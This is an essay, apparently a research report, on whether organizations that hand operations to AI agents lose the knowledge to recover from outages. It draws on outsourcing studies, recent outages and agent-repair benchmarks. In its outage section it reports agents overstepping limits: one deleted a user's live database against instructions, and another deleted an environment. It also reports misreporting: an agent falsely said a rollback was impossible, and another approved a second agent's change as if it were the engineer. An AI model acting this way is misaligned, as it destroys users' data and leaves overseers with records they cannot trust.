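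A frank comment can be very useful, though. In one place, Claude used 64 as a placeholder for the size of a table instead of carrying over the size from the old code, and said so in a comment. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. Anyone who traced a crash to that line could see immediately that 64 was meant to be temporary.

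### Comprehension debt and what experiments have measured

Comprehension debt is developers' term for the gap between the code a team runs and the code its people understand. They call it debt because the team benefits immediately and has difficulty later, when people have to repair something they do not understand. Cognitive debt is a broader term for the understanding and mental effort people give up when they let AI do their thinking, in any kind of work. Neither kind of debt has a standard unit, so a company can't look up how much it has.

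The closest measurements come from experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues. People who had used AI generally understood less of what they had worked with, except that the students Balepur and colleagues tested did not reliably do worse when they could see short pieces of their code.

That exception may be less reassuring for a large system, because the experimenters chose which pieces of code to show. A responder facing 800,000 lines has to decide where to look, which depends on knowing roughly how the system is organized. The students' weaker memory of their code therefore probably better predicts how people would do early in an incident. Once they find the right file, reading it should make up for much of what they did not know. Neither experiment tested professionals repairing a large system, so it is unclear how much longer an outage would last.

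### When agents improve people's understanding

People also lose track of systems that they maintain without agents. In another of Naur's examples, one group of programmers extended a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) written by another group. They had the full documentation, yet several times proposed clumsy additions that ignored features it described at length. The original group spotted these mistakes instantly. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original group's advice, so many additions had piled up that the original design was still visible but no longer effective.

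An agent could have helped here, because it can read all of a program's documentation before every change and point out that a feature already exists, much as the original group did. It can also write down knowledge that people have kept in their heads. Bun's developers used to avoid memory errors partly by "pay[ing] really close attention", in Sumner's words. Before the translation, he had Claude go through every data structure in the program and record how long each piece of memory needed to last. Other copies of Claude checked the results, and Sumner read them over. The team now has this in writing, and the Rust compiler enforces many of the rules, so the engineers should rarely have to diagnose some kinds of failure again.

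Agents can also uncover undocumented behavior, but only if they have something to check against. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss an old system's hidden behavior when they rewrite it. Anthropic had this problem when it rewrote the service that connects customers' programs to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but confirming that the new service matched the old one was harder, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers. The engineers used the existing service as the standard, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences and fixed them. Each difference revealed behavior that someone could then document. A company can no longer make this comparison once it switches off the old version.

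People can't ask an agent for explanations while it is down, but they can still read documents it has already written. If the ticket company had told its agent to update a page about login with every change, Rosa could have read in December that the records were in the search store. That page would have been more current than the guides most teams write for themselves. She would still have had to work out that customers were losing their sessions because the search store was full. The operators in Naur's example also had good documentation, and they often needed the fault-finders' help with that kind of step.

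## What outsourcing studies show about losing the ability to judge and take back work

When a company outsources its patent filing or its data center, the work continues, but its own employees stop doing it. For an organization as a whole, this is the closest precedent for handing operations to AI agents. Most experiments on automation test individuals for an hour or two, whereas researchers have followed companies that outsource for a decade or more, including some that later tried to take the work back.

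A client can lose integrative knowledge, an understanding of how the parts of a system or process work together. The ticket company's engineers lacked it in December, when none of them knew that login had come to depend on the search store.

### Companies that stopped filing their own patents

In *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, Reitzig and Wagner (2010) studied 504 of the most active European applicants at the European Patent Office from 1980 to 2001. In an average year, a company gave about half of its patent filing to outside law firms. Reitzig and Wagner examined whether this affected a later task, opposition, in which a company challenges a rival's patent. The company must file its challenge within nine months of the patent being granted, so it has to notice the patent quickly and know the field well enough to find a weakness.

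Drafting patent applications can help a company oppose its rivals' patents, even though different people do the two jobs in many companies. Whoever drafts an application has to search for earlier inventions, and the search also shows which rivals are working on what. An in-house attorney learns this while drafting, but an outside lawyer who sees the same documents does not know the client's strategy well enough to tell which rivals matter.

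The main estimate compares each company with itself over time. It covers only the 373 companies whose number of oppositions varied, since a company that never files any cannot show an effect. It adjusts for how many patents a company applied for, how its workload fluctuated and whether outside lawyers also handled its oppositions. A company that went from filing everything itself to outsourcing all of it filed 27% fewer oppositions to rival patents. The loss did not seem to accelerate at high levels of outsourcing, so even moderate outsourcing probably reduced oppositions.

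Meanwhile, the more a company relied on outside lawyers, the larger the share of its applications that succeeded. A manager who judged outsourcing by that success rate would have seen only an improvement. Average recovery time is misleading in the same way.

Reitzig and Wagner also tested whether it helps to keep some work in-house in every field. A company that outsources half its patent filing could give up chemistry and keep electronics, or keep half of each. Companies whose in-house and outsourced work covered the same fields in the same proportions filed about 7% more oppositions than those with no overlap. That would offset only part of a 27% loss, and the result held up better in some checks than in others. An operations team that keeps a few incidents on every service, rather than all the incidents on a few services, might therefore gain something, but probably not much.

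The number of oppositions measures how often companies challenged rivals' patents, not whether they chose the right ones or won. A company might also outsource its patent filing and file fewer oppositions because it has come to care less about patents. Reitzig and Wagner tried to adjust for such differences but could not rule them all out. Their case is stronger because outsourcing patent filing was still associated with fewer oppositions, even though companies that used outside lawyers for oppositions filed more of them. Expert help with oppositions did not replace what companies had learned from filing their own patents.

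In *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, Weigelt (2009) used a survey and archival records to study a related problem at banks that outsourced internet technology. Weigelt argues that a bank can buy technology that works and still be unable to fit it into its other processes or build on it, because it has learned less by doing and invested less of its own effort. Banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse in the market, but the harm was smaller for those with experience of an earlier, related technology.

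Market performance depends on much more than technical knowledge, so this is only indirect evidence about recovery. But the finding about prior experience suggests that the ticket company's longer-serving engineers will understand the agent's work better than Wen will.

### How Fiat lost the ability to judge its suppliers

Zirpoli and Becker's *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* describes what happened when the carmaker Fiat outsourced most of its design work. It draws on 79 interviews at 19 companies between 1997 and 2008, including 16 of Fiat's main suppliers, so it covers the same projects from both sides. From 1996, Fiat increasingly handed design and engineering to suppliers, until they engineered up to 85% of the value of the components in a new model. Fiat meant to specialize in fitting the parts together.

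MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes a European carmaker it calls Alpha, whose senior managers thought they should outsource the design of entire systems, partly because computer companies already did. Fiat treated the car as modular, meaning that separate teams could design each system independently as long as the connections between systems were standard.

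Cars were becoming less modular at the time. *Beyond product architecture*, an earlier working paper by Becker and Zirpoli (2011), illustrates this with the exhaust system. A supplier could once design the catalytic converter largely by itself. Then manufacturers added oxygen sensors whose readings went to software that adjusted the fuel supply. After that, nobody could get the best out of the converter without also understanding the fuel system, the engine and the software.

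About 3,200 people worked on Fiat's development projects, and those who had to combine the suppliers' components had only a vague idea of how to design such components. They gave suppliers incomplete specifications, so the parts did not work together as intended and had to be redesigned. Fiat's engineers largely ceded control of day-to-day discussions to the suppliers' engineers. One supplier engineer told the researchers that a customer who had never designed a complex component could not really control the people who did.

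Most of the cars still performed as intended by the time they went on sale, but they were late and over budget, which was a major reason they struggled to break even. An organization that depends on agents could similarly restore service after every incident but take longer and spend more to do it. If managers record only whether each incident was resolved, they will not see the decline.

Becker and Zirpoli met engineers in Fiat's research centers who still understood the whole range of technology in a car, but the people making decisions on the projects did not. An operations department could similarly keep a few excellent specialists while the engineer on call at 3 a.m. can't tell whether the agent's proposed repair makes sense.

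Fiat is only one company, and its troubles had several causes. Its managers were also explaining a failure in hindsight, when outsourcing may have been convenient to blame. The suppliers' accounts make their explanation more credible, as does the specific chain of events from vague specifications to redesign and delay.

### Companies that know more than they make

Other companies outsourced a great deal and stayed capable. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied the control systems of aircraft engines. They argue that a company whose products combine many technologies needs to know more than it uses in its own production, because the technologies advance at different speeds and the parts affect each other unpredictably. This extra knowledge lets the company coordinate its suppliers and deal with the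 resulting mismatches.

Fujitsu is the clearest example of outsourcing that did no apparent harm. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) takes the case from earlier research on hard disk makers. Fujitsu and its competitors all relied heavily on suppliers for components. When a new kind of magnetic head made the parts of a drive much more dependent on each other, Fujitsu handled the change best because its laboratories had continued to work on materials, components and the drive as a whole. Competitors that had let this knowledge go could not coordinate the new design.

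*Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor* (Takeishi, 2002) similarly found that when suppliers designed components for Japanese carmakers, the designs were better if the carmaker knew more about the component. Takeishi therefore distinguishes who performs a task from who has the knowledge to perform it. In principle, a company could give a task to an AI agent and keep the knowledge needed to perform it.

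Keeping knowledge of outsourced components is difficult. Zirpoli and Becker point out that Toyota, often cited as a model of successful outsourcing, never fully handed over the technologies that mattered most. It kept developing some of them itself, including production tools, which required heavy spending on in-house research and development. Fujitsu also kept its own researchers at work. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that following technical advances from the outside, or shadowing a supplier's engineering, might not be enough to keep component knowledge up to date.

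It is harder to explain why Fujitsu's laboratories helped so much when Fiat's research centers did not. Fiat's centers mainly monitored the long-term development of the outsourced technologies, while suppliers' engineers took over the design work on each project. Knowledge probably helps only if it reaches the people who make the daily decisions, and at Fiat it mostly did not reach them.

The favorable cases are less reassuring for a company that adopts agents to save money. To follow Fujitsu or Toyota, it would have to spend part of the savings on engineers who do work the agent could do more cheaply. Those engineers would look unnecessary until the technology changed or something broke.

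### Taking the work back

The standard remedy for too much outsourcing is backsourcing, or taking the work back in-house. Fiat considered it in the early 2000s, but a manager told Zirpoli and Becker that the company had "no money and no time". Fiat nearly went bankrupt in 2004.

Under new management in 2005, Fiat took back part of the work. It rated each component on how much it affected what customers valued, such as comfort or handling, and how much it depended on the rest of the car. Components such as the suspension scored high on both, so Fiat developed the skill to design them in-house. It outsourced the brakes with very detailed specifications, designed the safety system jointly with a supplier, and gave suppliers only broad instructions for the air conditioning.

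Even then, Fiat had too few engineers to do this for every car, so it chose one model in each market segment as a template and took charge of engineering all of that car's key systems. Suppliers could then develop later models in the segment from the template, sometimes designing the whole car. Fiat also signed a new kind of contract that paid suppliers to teach Fiat's engineers particular things, rather than to deliver a component. Zirpoli and Becker conclude that engineers may need to do this work only occasionally to maintain their competence.

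The study cites development times as evidence that engineers regained competence. The Fiat Bravo took 18 months, eight fewer than the Stilo on which it was based, and two other derived models took about as long as the Bravo. But a car that reuses existing designs should be faster to develop anyway. The Stilo also went on sale in 2001, four years before the new system began, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from what engineers learned on template projects. The interviews are better evidence, though they depend on managers' judgment of their own reform.

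Ejodame and Oshri, in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*, examined seven cases in which companies brought outsourced work completely back in-house. What the companies had to rebuild depended on how much specialist skill the work needed and how many other departments it involved.

| Work brought back | What the client had to rebuild | How it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Savings transactions at a bank; freight planning at a chemicals distributor | The ability to operate a fairly predictable system | Manuals and scripts, with one day of training at the distributor |
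| Accounts of customers who had died, at the same bank | Knowledge of which departments to involve in each case | Contact databases and training from the supplier's own team |
| Check clearing at the same bank | The judgment to spot forgeries | Guidelines, specialists and experience built up over time |
| Data centers at a carmaker, a drug company and an insurer | Specialist skills and close coordination between teams | Experienced hires and a trial run at the drug company; up to 12 months of work at the insurer |

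The bank had outsourced its savings transactions for 11 years and had few people or systems left that could process them, yet it found new staff easy to train. So work that has been outsourced for years is not always hard to take back. If an agent has been doing something as predictable as clearing full disks, people could probably relearn it in a day from a good runbook.

The accounts of customers who had died were harder for the bank, even though the work required no specialist training. One customer might have a mortgage and a joint account, another a credit card and life insurance, so employees had to work out whom to contact each time. The bank had to relearn who knew what. Written records helped, but the bank also needed the supplier's team to come over and train its staff.

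For checks, a supplier could hand over guidelines but not the experience needed to spot fraud. Ejodame and Oshri give the example of a check for £1,200 on which the forger writes the "1" in disappearing ink. One bank pays out £1,200, but the check reads £200 when it reaches the other bank. Interviewees said people took years to learn to detect fraud, and that the process had far more exceptions than anyone had written down. The bank ran the service itself for two years, then outsourced it again, this time to a clearing house owned jointly by several banks.

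The data center cases are closest to the work that companies now give to agents. The drug company tested whether it could run its servers before taking more of them back, and recruited people who already had the skills. An interviewee at the insurer said it was still simplifying its processes five years later. All these companies chose when to take the work back and could prepare for it. A company that finds out during an outage that it needs to run its own systems may have only hours to prepare.

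These figures probably make backsourcing look easier than it is, because the client took the work back in all seven cases. Companies that tried and failed, or never dared to try, are missing. Ejodame and Oshri also interviewed only 14 people, nine of them at the chemicals distributor, and the interviews didn't measure how well the companies handled incidents afterward.

### Where an agent differs from a supplier

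The patent finding probably applies best to AI agents, because the loss of knowledge did not depend on who took over the work. In-house attorneys learned about rivals by searching for earlier inventions, and they would also have stopped learning if software had done the search. Engineers who no longer clear disks or tune databases lose similar incidental knowledge.

However, an agent might pass on more of that knowledge than a law firm would. Reitzig and Wagner thought it difficult for companies to buy the missing information from their lawyers, because the lawyers did not know the companies' wider strategy and coordinating with them was expensive. An agent with access to a company's plans, code and past incidents can have much more of that context and write up what it notices at almost no cost. The 27% figure concerns a different task, and an agent that reports well could reduce the loss,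 so the figure should not be used to estimate how much worse engineers would get at diagnosis.

Companies that use AI agents can rely only partly on their vendors to teach them the work. Fiat could pay its suppliers to teach because they employed people who knew the work, and the bank could bring in its supplier's team. An agent's vendor employs people who know the AI model, but they have usually never seen the client's system. If the ticket company's agent fails, no one at the vendor can explain how the email service works. The company also can't hire engineers who did the work, as it might from an outsourcing supplier, because the agent did it. Taking work back from an agent without planning could therefore be harder than taking it back from an outsourcing company.

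A planned takeover could be easier from an agent than from an outsourcing supplier, because the agent can teach the engineers itself, at any hour, and copies of it can answer fifty of them at once. A supplier might also withhold knowledge to keep its customer dependent. The agent's vendor also wants to keep its customers, but it gains little by having the agent explain a customer's own code badly.

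Easy access to answers is not enough for engineers to learn, though. Fiat's engineers worked in the same teams as the suppliers' engineers and still did not learn how the components worked. Zirpoli and Becker found that engineers who are busy managing a project and do not get into technical detail with a supplier's engineers learn little, even when they sit beside them. An engineer who spends the day assigning tasks to agents and approving results is in much the same position. The agents would answer questions, but the engineer may have no time to ask and no immediate need to know.

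Companies that use agents should also keep more of what they need to take work back. Companies that outsource often move experts to the supplier or retrain them for other jobs, and Ejodame and Oshri note that they may also give up equipment. With an agent, the company usually keeps control of the code, logs and servers, and the engineers may stay too. The insurer's 12 months could therefore be too long an estimate for a company in its first few years with an agent. The estimate becomes more realistic as the engineers who once ran the systems leave, particularly if the agent has rebuilt large parts of the systems they knew.

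In one respect, the danger may be greater with agents than with outsourcing. Fiat outsourced the design of components but still fitted them together itself. Its engineers' ignorance led to costly redesigns that managers could see, yet Fiat still took about nine years to change course. An agent can also do the fitting. It can change login and search in one afternoon and read the code on both sides of the connection, so it may well avoid the mismatches that Fiat had to pay for. But then the engineers' ordinary work doesn't reveal that they no longer understand how the parts fit together. They might discover this only in a novel incident, when they need that understanding most.

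Outsourcing suppliers also typically take on more responsibility than AI vendors do. A supplier agrees to deliver a service and may share the cost when something goes wrong, as with the bank's check-clearing supplier, which was liable for fraud up to a certain amount. The supplier can also keep the service running while the client prepares to take over. An AI vendor usually sells access to a model without promising that the customer's website will work. The customer remains fully responsible for a system it may no longer understand, and it can lose the agent without any handover, as Bun's team did when it lost access to the model that had rewritten Bun's code.

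A company can probably replace an AI agent much faster than it could replace an outsourcing supplier. A new supplier needs months to hire and train people, whereas a second agent can start reading the code and logs immediately. This protects the company from the failure of a single vendor, provided the second agent can do the job. It does not help the company's own engineers take over, and if switching is easy, managers will have less reason to pay for engineers who could.

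## What recent outages show

Researchers have had decades to follow outsourcing companies, but outages involving AI agents are recent. Most of the evidence about them comes from company statements, news reports and stories engineers tell each other. These sources mainly explain why a system broke. They help in judging an organization's ability to recover only if they also report what people needed to know to restore the system, and who knew it.

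### Agents that deleted things at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one, and it restored the data.

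Lemkin did not need to know how Replit stored its backups, because Replit's engineers had built that knowledge into the rollback feature. He only had to doubt the agent's claim and check it, which took very little effort. If the agent had warned him that a rollback would destroy newer records, he would have needed someone who understood the database to tell him whether to risk it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began separating the databases agents use for development from the live ones.

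Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment Cost Explorer runs in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader access permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

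Both accounts can be true, since an agent can delete an environment only if someone's permissions allow it. But neither explains why the outage lasted 13 hours. Recreating an environment can be slow if nobody knows everything it contained, such as a setting someone changed by hand two years earlier. It can also be slow because a large amount of data has to load, even when the engineers know exactly what to do. Lost knowledge would have lengthened the outage only if the engineers had to work out what was missing.

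In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code.

The approval rule is mainly a way to prevent failures. It could also help with recovery, because senior engineers would see more of what agents change. However, people learn less from reviewing a change than from writing it. The rule depends on Amazon continuing to have senior engineers who know the systems well enough to spot a bad change.

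### Microsoft 365 on November 12 and 13

In November 2026, many customers could not use Microsoft 365, a set of online office services that includes Outlook email and Teams meetings, for almost a full day. Microsoft has said that AI agents had nothing to do with the failure. The outage is still useful evidence because engineers had to recover from something that the company's automation could not handle.

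Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, November 20, 2026) traces the outage to a Windows defect that did no harm until particular conditions arose. The defect affected the gateway servers that carry traffic for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the servers would have coped with all three conditions at once.

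*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) uses the preliminary report of November 15 to explain how the failure spread. An update in July introduced the defect. The update passed its load tests, but those focused on less powerful machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the next healthy server, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, the share of unresponsive servers peaked at more than 80%.

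Detecting a failure as large as the global Outlook outage took little expertise, since servers were failing their automated health checks. Microsoft still didn't notify customers until about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

Diagnosis and containment were much harder. Microsoft reported in one public update, collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), that engineers had found a core process on the servers becoming overwhelmed, but that their actions so far had not relieved it as much as they expected. More than 12 hours into the outage, Microsoft was reporting only "marginal success", according to an Al Jazeera article quoted in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World* (Heer, 2026).

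When servers came back online, the waiting traffic brought them down again, much as the auto-scaler's new web servers overwhelmed the database in the earlier example. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. Engineers tried isolating some of the servers, restarting them and letting traffic back in to see if they stayed up.

Rollback and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) could not quickly remove the defect either. Constantin quotes a Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, who explained that this was because the defect was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that returned the affected part of Windows to its earlier behavior. The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later.

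To restore the service, engineers had to connect that day's symptoms with a change from July, understand that part of Windows well enough to alter it safely during an outage, and know how to reopen an overloaded service gradually. A runbook might have covered the gradual reopening, but it could hardly have covered which old change to suspect. The engineers may have used AI to write the update, but Microsoft still had people who knew these things or could work them out within a day.

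The outage therefore supports Bainbridge's point that people are left with the failures automation cannot handle. It is not evidence that Microsoft's engineers had become worse at handling them. A more practiced team might have finished in six hours, but the repair might also have taken any team a day.

Microsoft treated learning from its M365 outage as urgent. In *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*, Hale (2026) reports that the company said its work "doesn't end when service is restored". The follow-up work runs into 2027, according to 365Fanatic, and some of it has no date yet. Another failure from the same defect would be close to a routine incident.

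### The argument over that month's outages

Microsoft's outage was the first of several in a week. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), an engineer's blog post from November 18, lists nine outages and what each organization had disclosed about its own.

| Organization | Date | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | November 12 | A software defect |
| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | An overloaded network, possibly because of a new router in Arkansas |
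| Workday (payroll and personnel software) | November 13 | Services at the disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to live databases |
| Anthropic | November 13 | No details |
| United Airlines | November 16 | No details |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| National Security Agency | November 17 | A patch for flaws in the programming language PHP |
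| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| Marriott | November 17 | No details |

Anthropic sells agents, and Microsoft's outage also took down its Copilot AI tools. Engineers who relied on Copilot and kept Anthropic's Claude as a backup could have had trouble with both on November 13. The two outages had no known connection, but a second vendor protects a company only if both vendors are unlikely to fail at the same time.

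Many people suspected that AI was behind the outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, asked whether such outages could be the new normal. Microsoft had already said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in Tsai). Frank (2026), in *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*, reported that officials had found no evidence connecting the Microsoft and aviation failures.

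Discussion of the recent outages mixes several claims, most of them about why systems fail. One is that AI finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to rush to install patches, which then break things. Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities, but Hochstein found explicit reporting of this only for the agency's own outage.

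Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, blames the outages on incentives. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, notes that the organizations themselves attributed the failures to routine work on live systems. He argues that boards have spent 18 months asking their technology teams how much AI they use, so the teams have put speed ahead of stability. His article is an opinion piece and does not connect any particular outage to a decision made under that pressure. Goldstein also cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in basic IT systems. If disruptions are that common, several outages in the same week might be partly due to chance.

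Only the claim about staff cuts concerns recovery. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce* that less than three weeks before the outage, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, some 27% of its workforce. Tsai quotes Al Jazeera, where a commentator named Goodwins said that the experienced people who built the systems had left, causing a "draining of corporate memory".

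The defect dates from July, so the October offer cannot have caused it. The offer could have slowed the recovery only if engineers who knew the gateway servers had accepted it and left within three weeks. Goodwins was speaking of people who had already left, which is more plausible, but in the quoted remarks he does not identify anyone who was missing or anything the remaining engineers failed to understand. He also spoke on November 13, before Microsoft had published any report on the outage. He correctly described how returning servers were being swamped, so he understood the failure, but that is not evidence about who had left.

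Microsoft's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Betteridge (2026), in *Ten Blue Links, "have you tried turning Microsoft off and on again?"*, accepts that AI-written code probably did not fail, but argues that adopting AI affects a company in other ways, including what it spends money on. He notes that Microsoft had cut staff. Heer thought it too early to blame buyouts, layoffs or AI, but found it hard to trust a company that sells AI tools for developers when it rules them out as even a partial cause.

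Microsoft issued its denial while it was still restoring service. In the same statement, it attributed the outage to "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and a recent network change. Two days later, it traced the outage to the July update. The denial may well be correct, since a company can probably find out quickly whether an agent made a particular change. It would take much longer to find out whether the responders lacked knowledge that former colleagues had, and Microsoft did not address that in the statement.

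### A repair in a language the responders did not know

In his conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, describes a case in which missing knowledge clearly affected a recovery. He retells incidents that engineers at various companies shared with one another, so he did not work on all of them.

A company was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go, and both versions were running. The Go version did not handle one unusual case and left some data without the labels it needed, which caused an incident. The responders knew that the Java version handled the case correctly, so they had AI translate that code into Go. They used AI because they did not know Go, and for the same reason they found the result difficult to review. They had also forgotten to ask for tests, so the code had none. They deployed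 it, and it caused another incident.

The team deployed the service two or three times, then spent days cleaning up. Reed estimates that the AI-written code made the incident two to three times as long, but adds, "I can't prove that." If the incident took six days, it would otherwise have taken two or three by his estimate.

That depends on what the team would have done instead. A Go programmer might have written the missing piece in an afternoon. Without AI, the same responders might have spent two days learning enough Go to write it themselves and still made a mistake. In this case AI clearly compares badly with an expert, but perhaps not with the team on its own.

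The gap in the team's knowledge predated the use of AI. The person who wrote the Go service had left long before, and the team that owned it knew little Go. But using AI let the responders go ahead without filling the gap, and hid it from the coordinator. Reed is confident that a coordinator who had known they were using AI would have brought in more people, and probably found someone who knew Go. Someone elsewhere in the company may have had the knowledge, as Hal did at the ticket company, but nobody looked for them.

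Models have improved since then, and the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust shows how much they can now do. But Sumner had thorough tests and knew the original program very well. Responders who have no tests and don't know the language would still have trouble recognizing a bad translation, even if they encountered one less often.

Another story shows how an agent can make the record of an incident misleading. An engineer asked Claude to confirm with them before changing some text. Claude passed the job to a second agent and then approved that agent's work itself, as if it were the engineer. The change caused an incident. Anyone who skimmed the record could have concluded that a person had checked the change.

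Reed also gives figures for the effect of good and bad AI advice, from an experiment with nurses. They performed 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. If these gains and losses add up, and we take the middle of each range, the AI would help overall as long as it was misleading less than about 36% of the time. AI advice is probably well below that rate on routine incidents but may exceed it on novel ones. The 36% is only a rough guide, partly because the nurses were not repairing software.

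### What incident reports can prove

In the Lemkin incident, an agent was wrong about how to undo its own damage. In the Microsoft outage, automated recovery and ordinary rollback both failed, and people had to write a repair. A single well-documented incident can prove that such a failure is possible, but not how often such failures happen or whether people are becoming slower to recover.

The organizations say little about lost human knowledge in their own explanations of the outages. Amazon blamed access permissions, and the summary of Microsoft's final report lists a defect and three operating conditions. Goodwins and Reed say most clearly that missing knowledge mattered, but Goodwins was outside Microsoft and Reed was repeating what other engineers had told him.

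This is weak evidence that lost knowledge was not a factor, because companies rarely have a reason to look for it. An investigation normally stops when it has found what broke and how to prevent a repeat. To blame lost knowledge, investigators would have to compare the actual response with how people who were not there would have responded. The company would also be admitting that its staff cuts or its use of agents had been a mistake, which is especially awkward for Amazon and Microsoft because they sell such agents. Critics have their own reasons to blame AI, and the Financial Times's sources on Amazon were anonymous.

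Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Outages that a capable engineer ends within minutes or an agent fixes overnight do not reach the news, so a collection of famous outages would make both people and agents look worse at recovery than they are.

Agents could make incident reports less informative about people. Reed objects to having AI write these reports because it summarizes what is in the record, whereas a good investigator looks for what is missing from it. He mentions an incident that happened because somebody came back from vacation. Such reports would also easily miss the loss of knowledge. Rosa's messages during the login outage would show that she contacted Marek, then Joyce, then everyone, but not that a year earlier she would have needed to contact only Marek.

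Companies would have to record some things that incident reports usually leave out.

| What to record | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| How long each responder has worked on the failed system | Knowledge lost through turnover from knowledge lost by people who stayed |
| When each responder last diagnosed a failure there without an agent | Lack of practice from lack of experience |
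| How long each step of recovery took | A slow diagnosis from a repair that is slow whoever does it |
| Whether an agent was available, and what it did | Recovery with an agent from recovery without one |
| Whether the incident was routine or novel | Faster routine repairs from slower novel ones |

Even with these records, one company alone could rarely measure the effect. Suppose two-thirds of its novel incidents take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the median one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in recovery time, by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 33 novel incidents from before it adopted agents and 33 from after. At five incidents a year, collecting them would take more than six years on each side, and the systems and staff would also change in that time. To detect a 20% increase, it would need about 470 incidents on each side.

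Fifty such companies would together have 250 novel incidents a year. If some adopted agents later than others, researchers could compare the two groups over the same months, which would make a general rise in patching or a wave of layoffs less likely to distort the result. They would still have to allow for differences between companies, since those with the most reliable systems might also adopt agents first.

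## Whether agents can do the recovering themselves

Incident reports can't yet show whether people are getting worse at recovery, but a decline would matter much less if agents could find and repair faults better than practiced engineers. Programmers have given up skills before. Compilers took over writing instructions for the processor, and cloud providers, which rent out computers in their own data centers, took over replacing failed disks. Most software engineers today couldn't do either job, and few companies would pay them to practice.

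### Where the knowledge went

With compilers and cloud hosting, the knowledge moved to specialists. The people who build compilers still understand them, and because many programmers use the same few compilers, someone else has usually run into a bug first. Cloud companies employ people who replace disks all day. But no other company uses the ticket company's login service. If the agent that rebuilt it is unavailable and the company's engineers don't understand it, they have no outside specialists to call.

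A compiler also leaves programmers with source code they can read, and it normally translates the same code the same way every time, so they can quickly rule out the compiler when something breaks. An agent changes the source code itself and might do the same job differently if asked twice.

Still, the cloud precedent partly supports delegation. When a cloud provider goes down, most of its customers wait, because a few hours of waiting cost less than running their own data center. A company could reasonably choose to wait out an agent outage too, provided that its agents recover systems well whenever they are available.

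### How well agents repair systems now

Three benchmarks give agents a running application, break something in it and check whether the agents repair it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems, one at a time. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents 20, and passes a repair only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the fix lasts and the agent changes nothing it shouldn't. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces about sixty faults in an hour, so around six are active at once.

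| Benchmark | Best-scoring setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym (May) | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct diagnosis and working repair in 61% of runs |
| Incident-Arena (October) | GPT-6 Astra | Safe, lasting repair in 64% of runs |
| SRE-Marathon (September) | Keep-agent, an alert-handling agent, with Kimi K2.5 | 41 points out of 100; under 2% of faults repaired |

These scores don't measure how many ordinary incidents agents could resolve. Fu and colleagues looked for tasks that expose weaknesses in the best models, so an agent that passes 64% of them might handle a much larger share of a normal month's incidents. Tian and colleagues tested cheaper models, ran them only every two minutes and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. Few human teams would do well under those conditions either. But a large outage also produces many alarms at once, and as faults accumulated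 in the test, the agents wrote many more reports but took few extra actions. A simple rule-based program with no AI came second.

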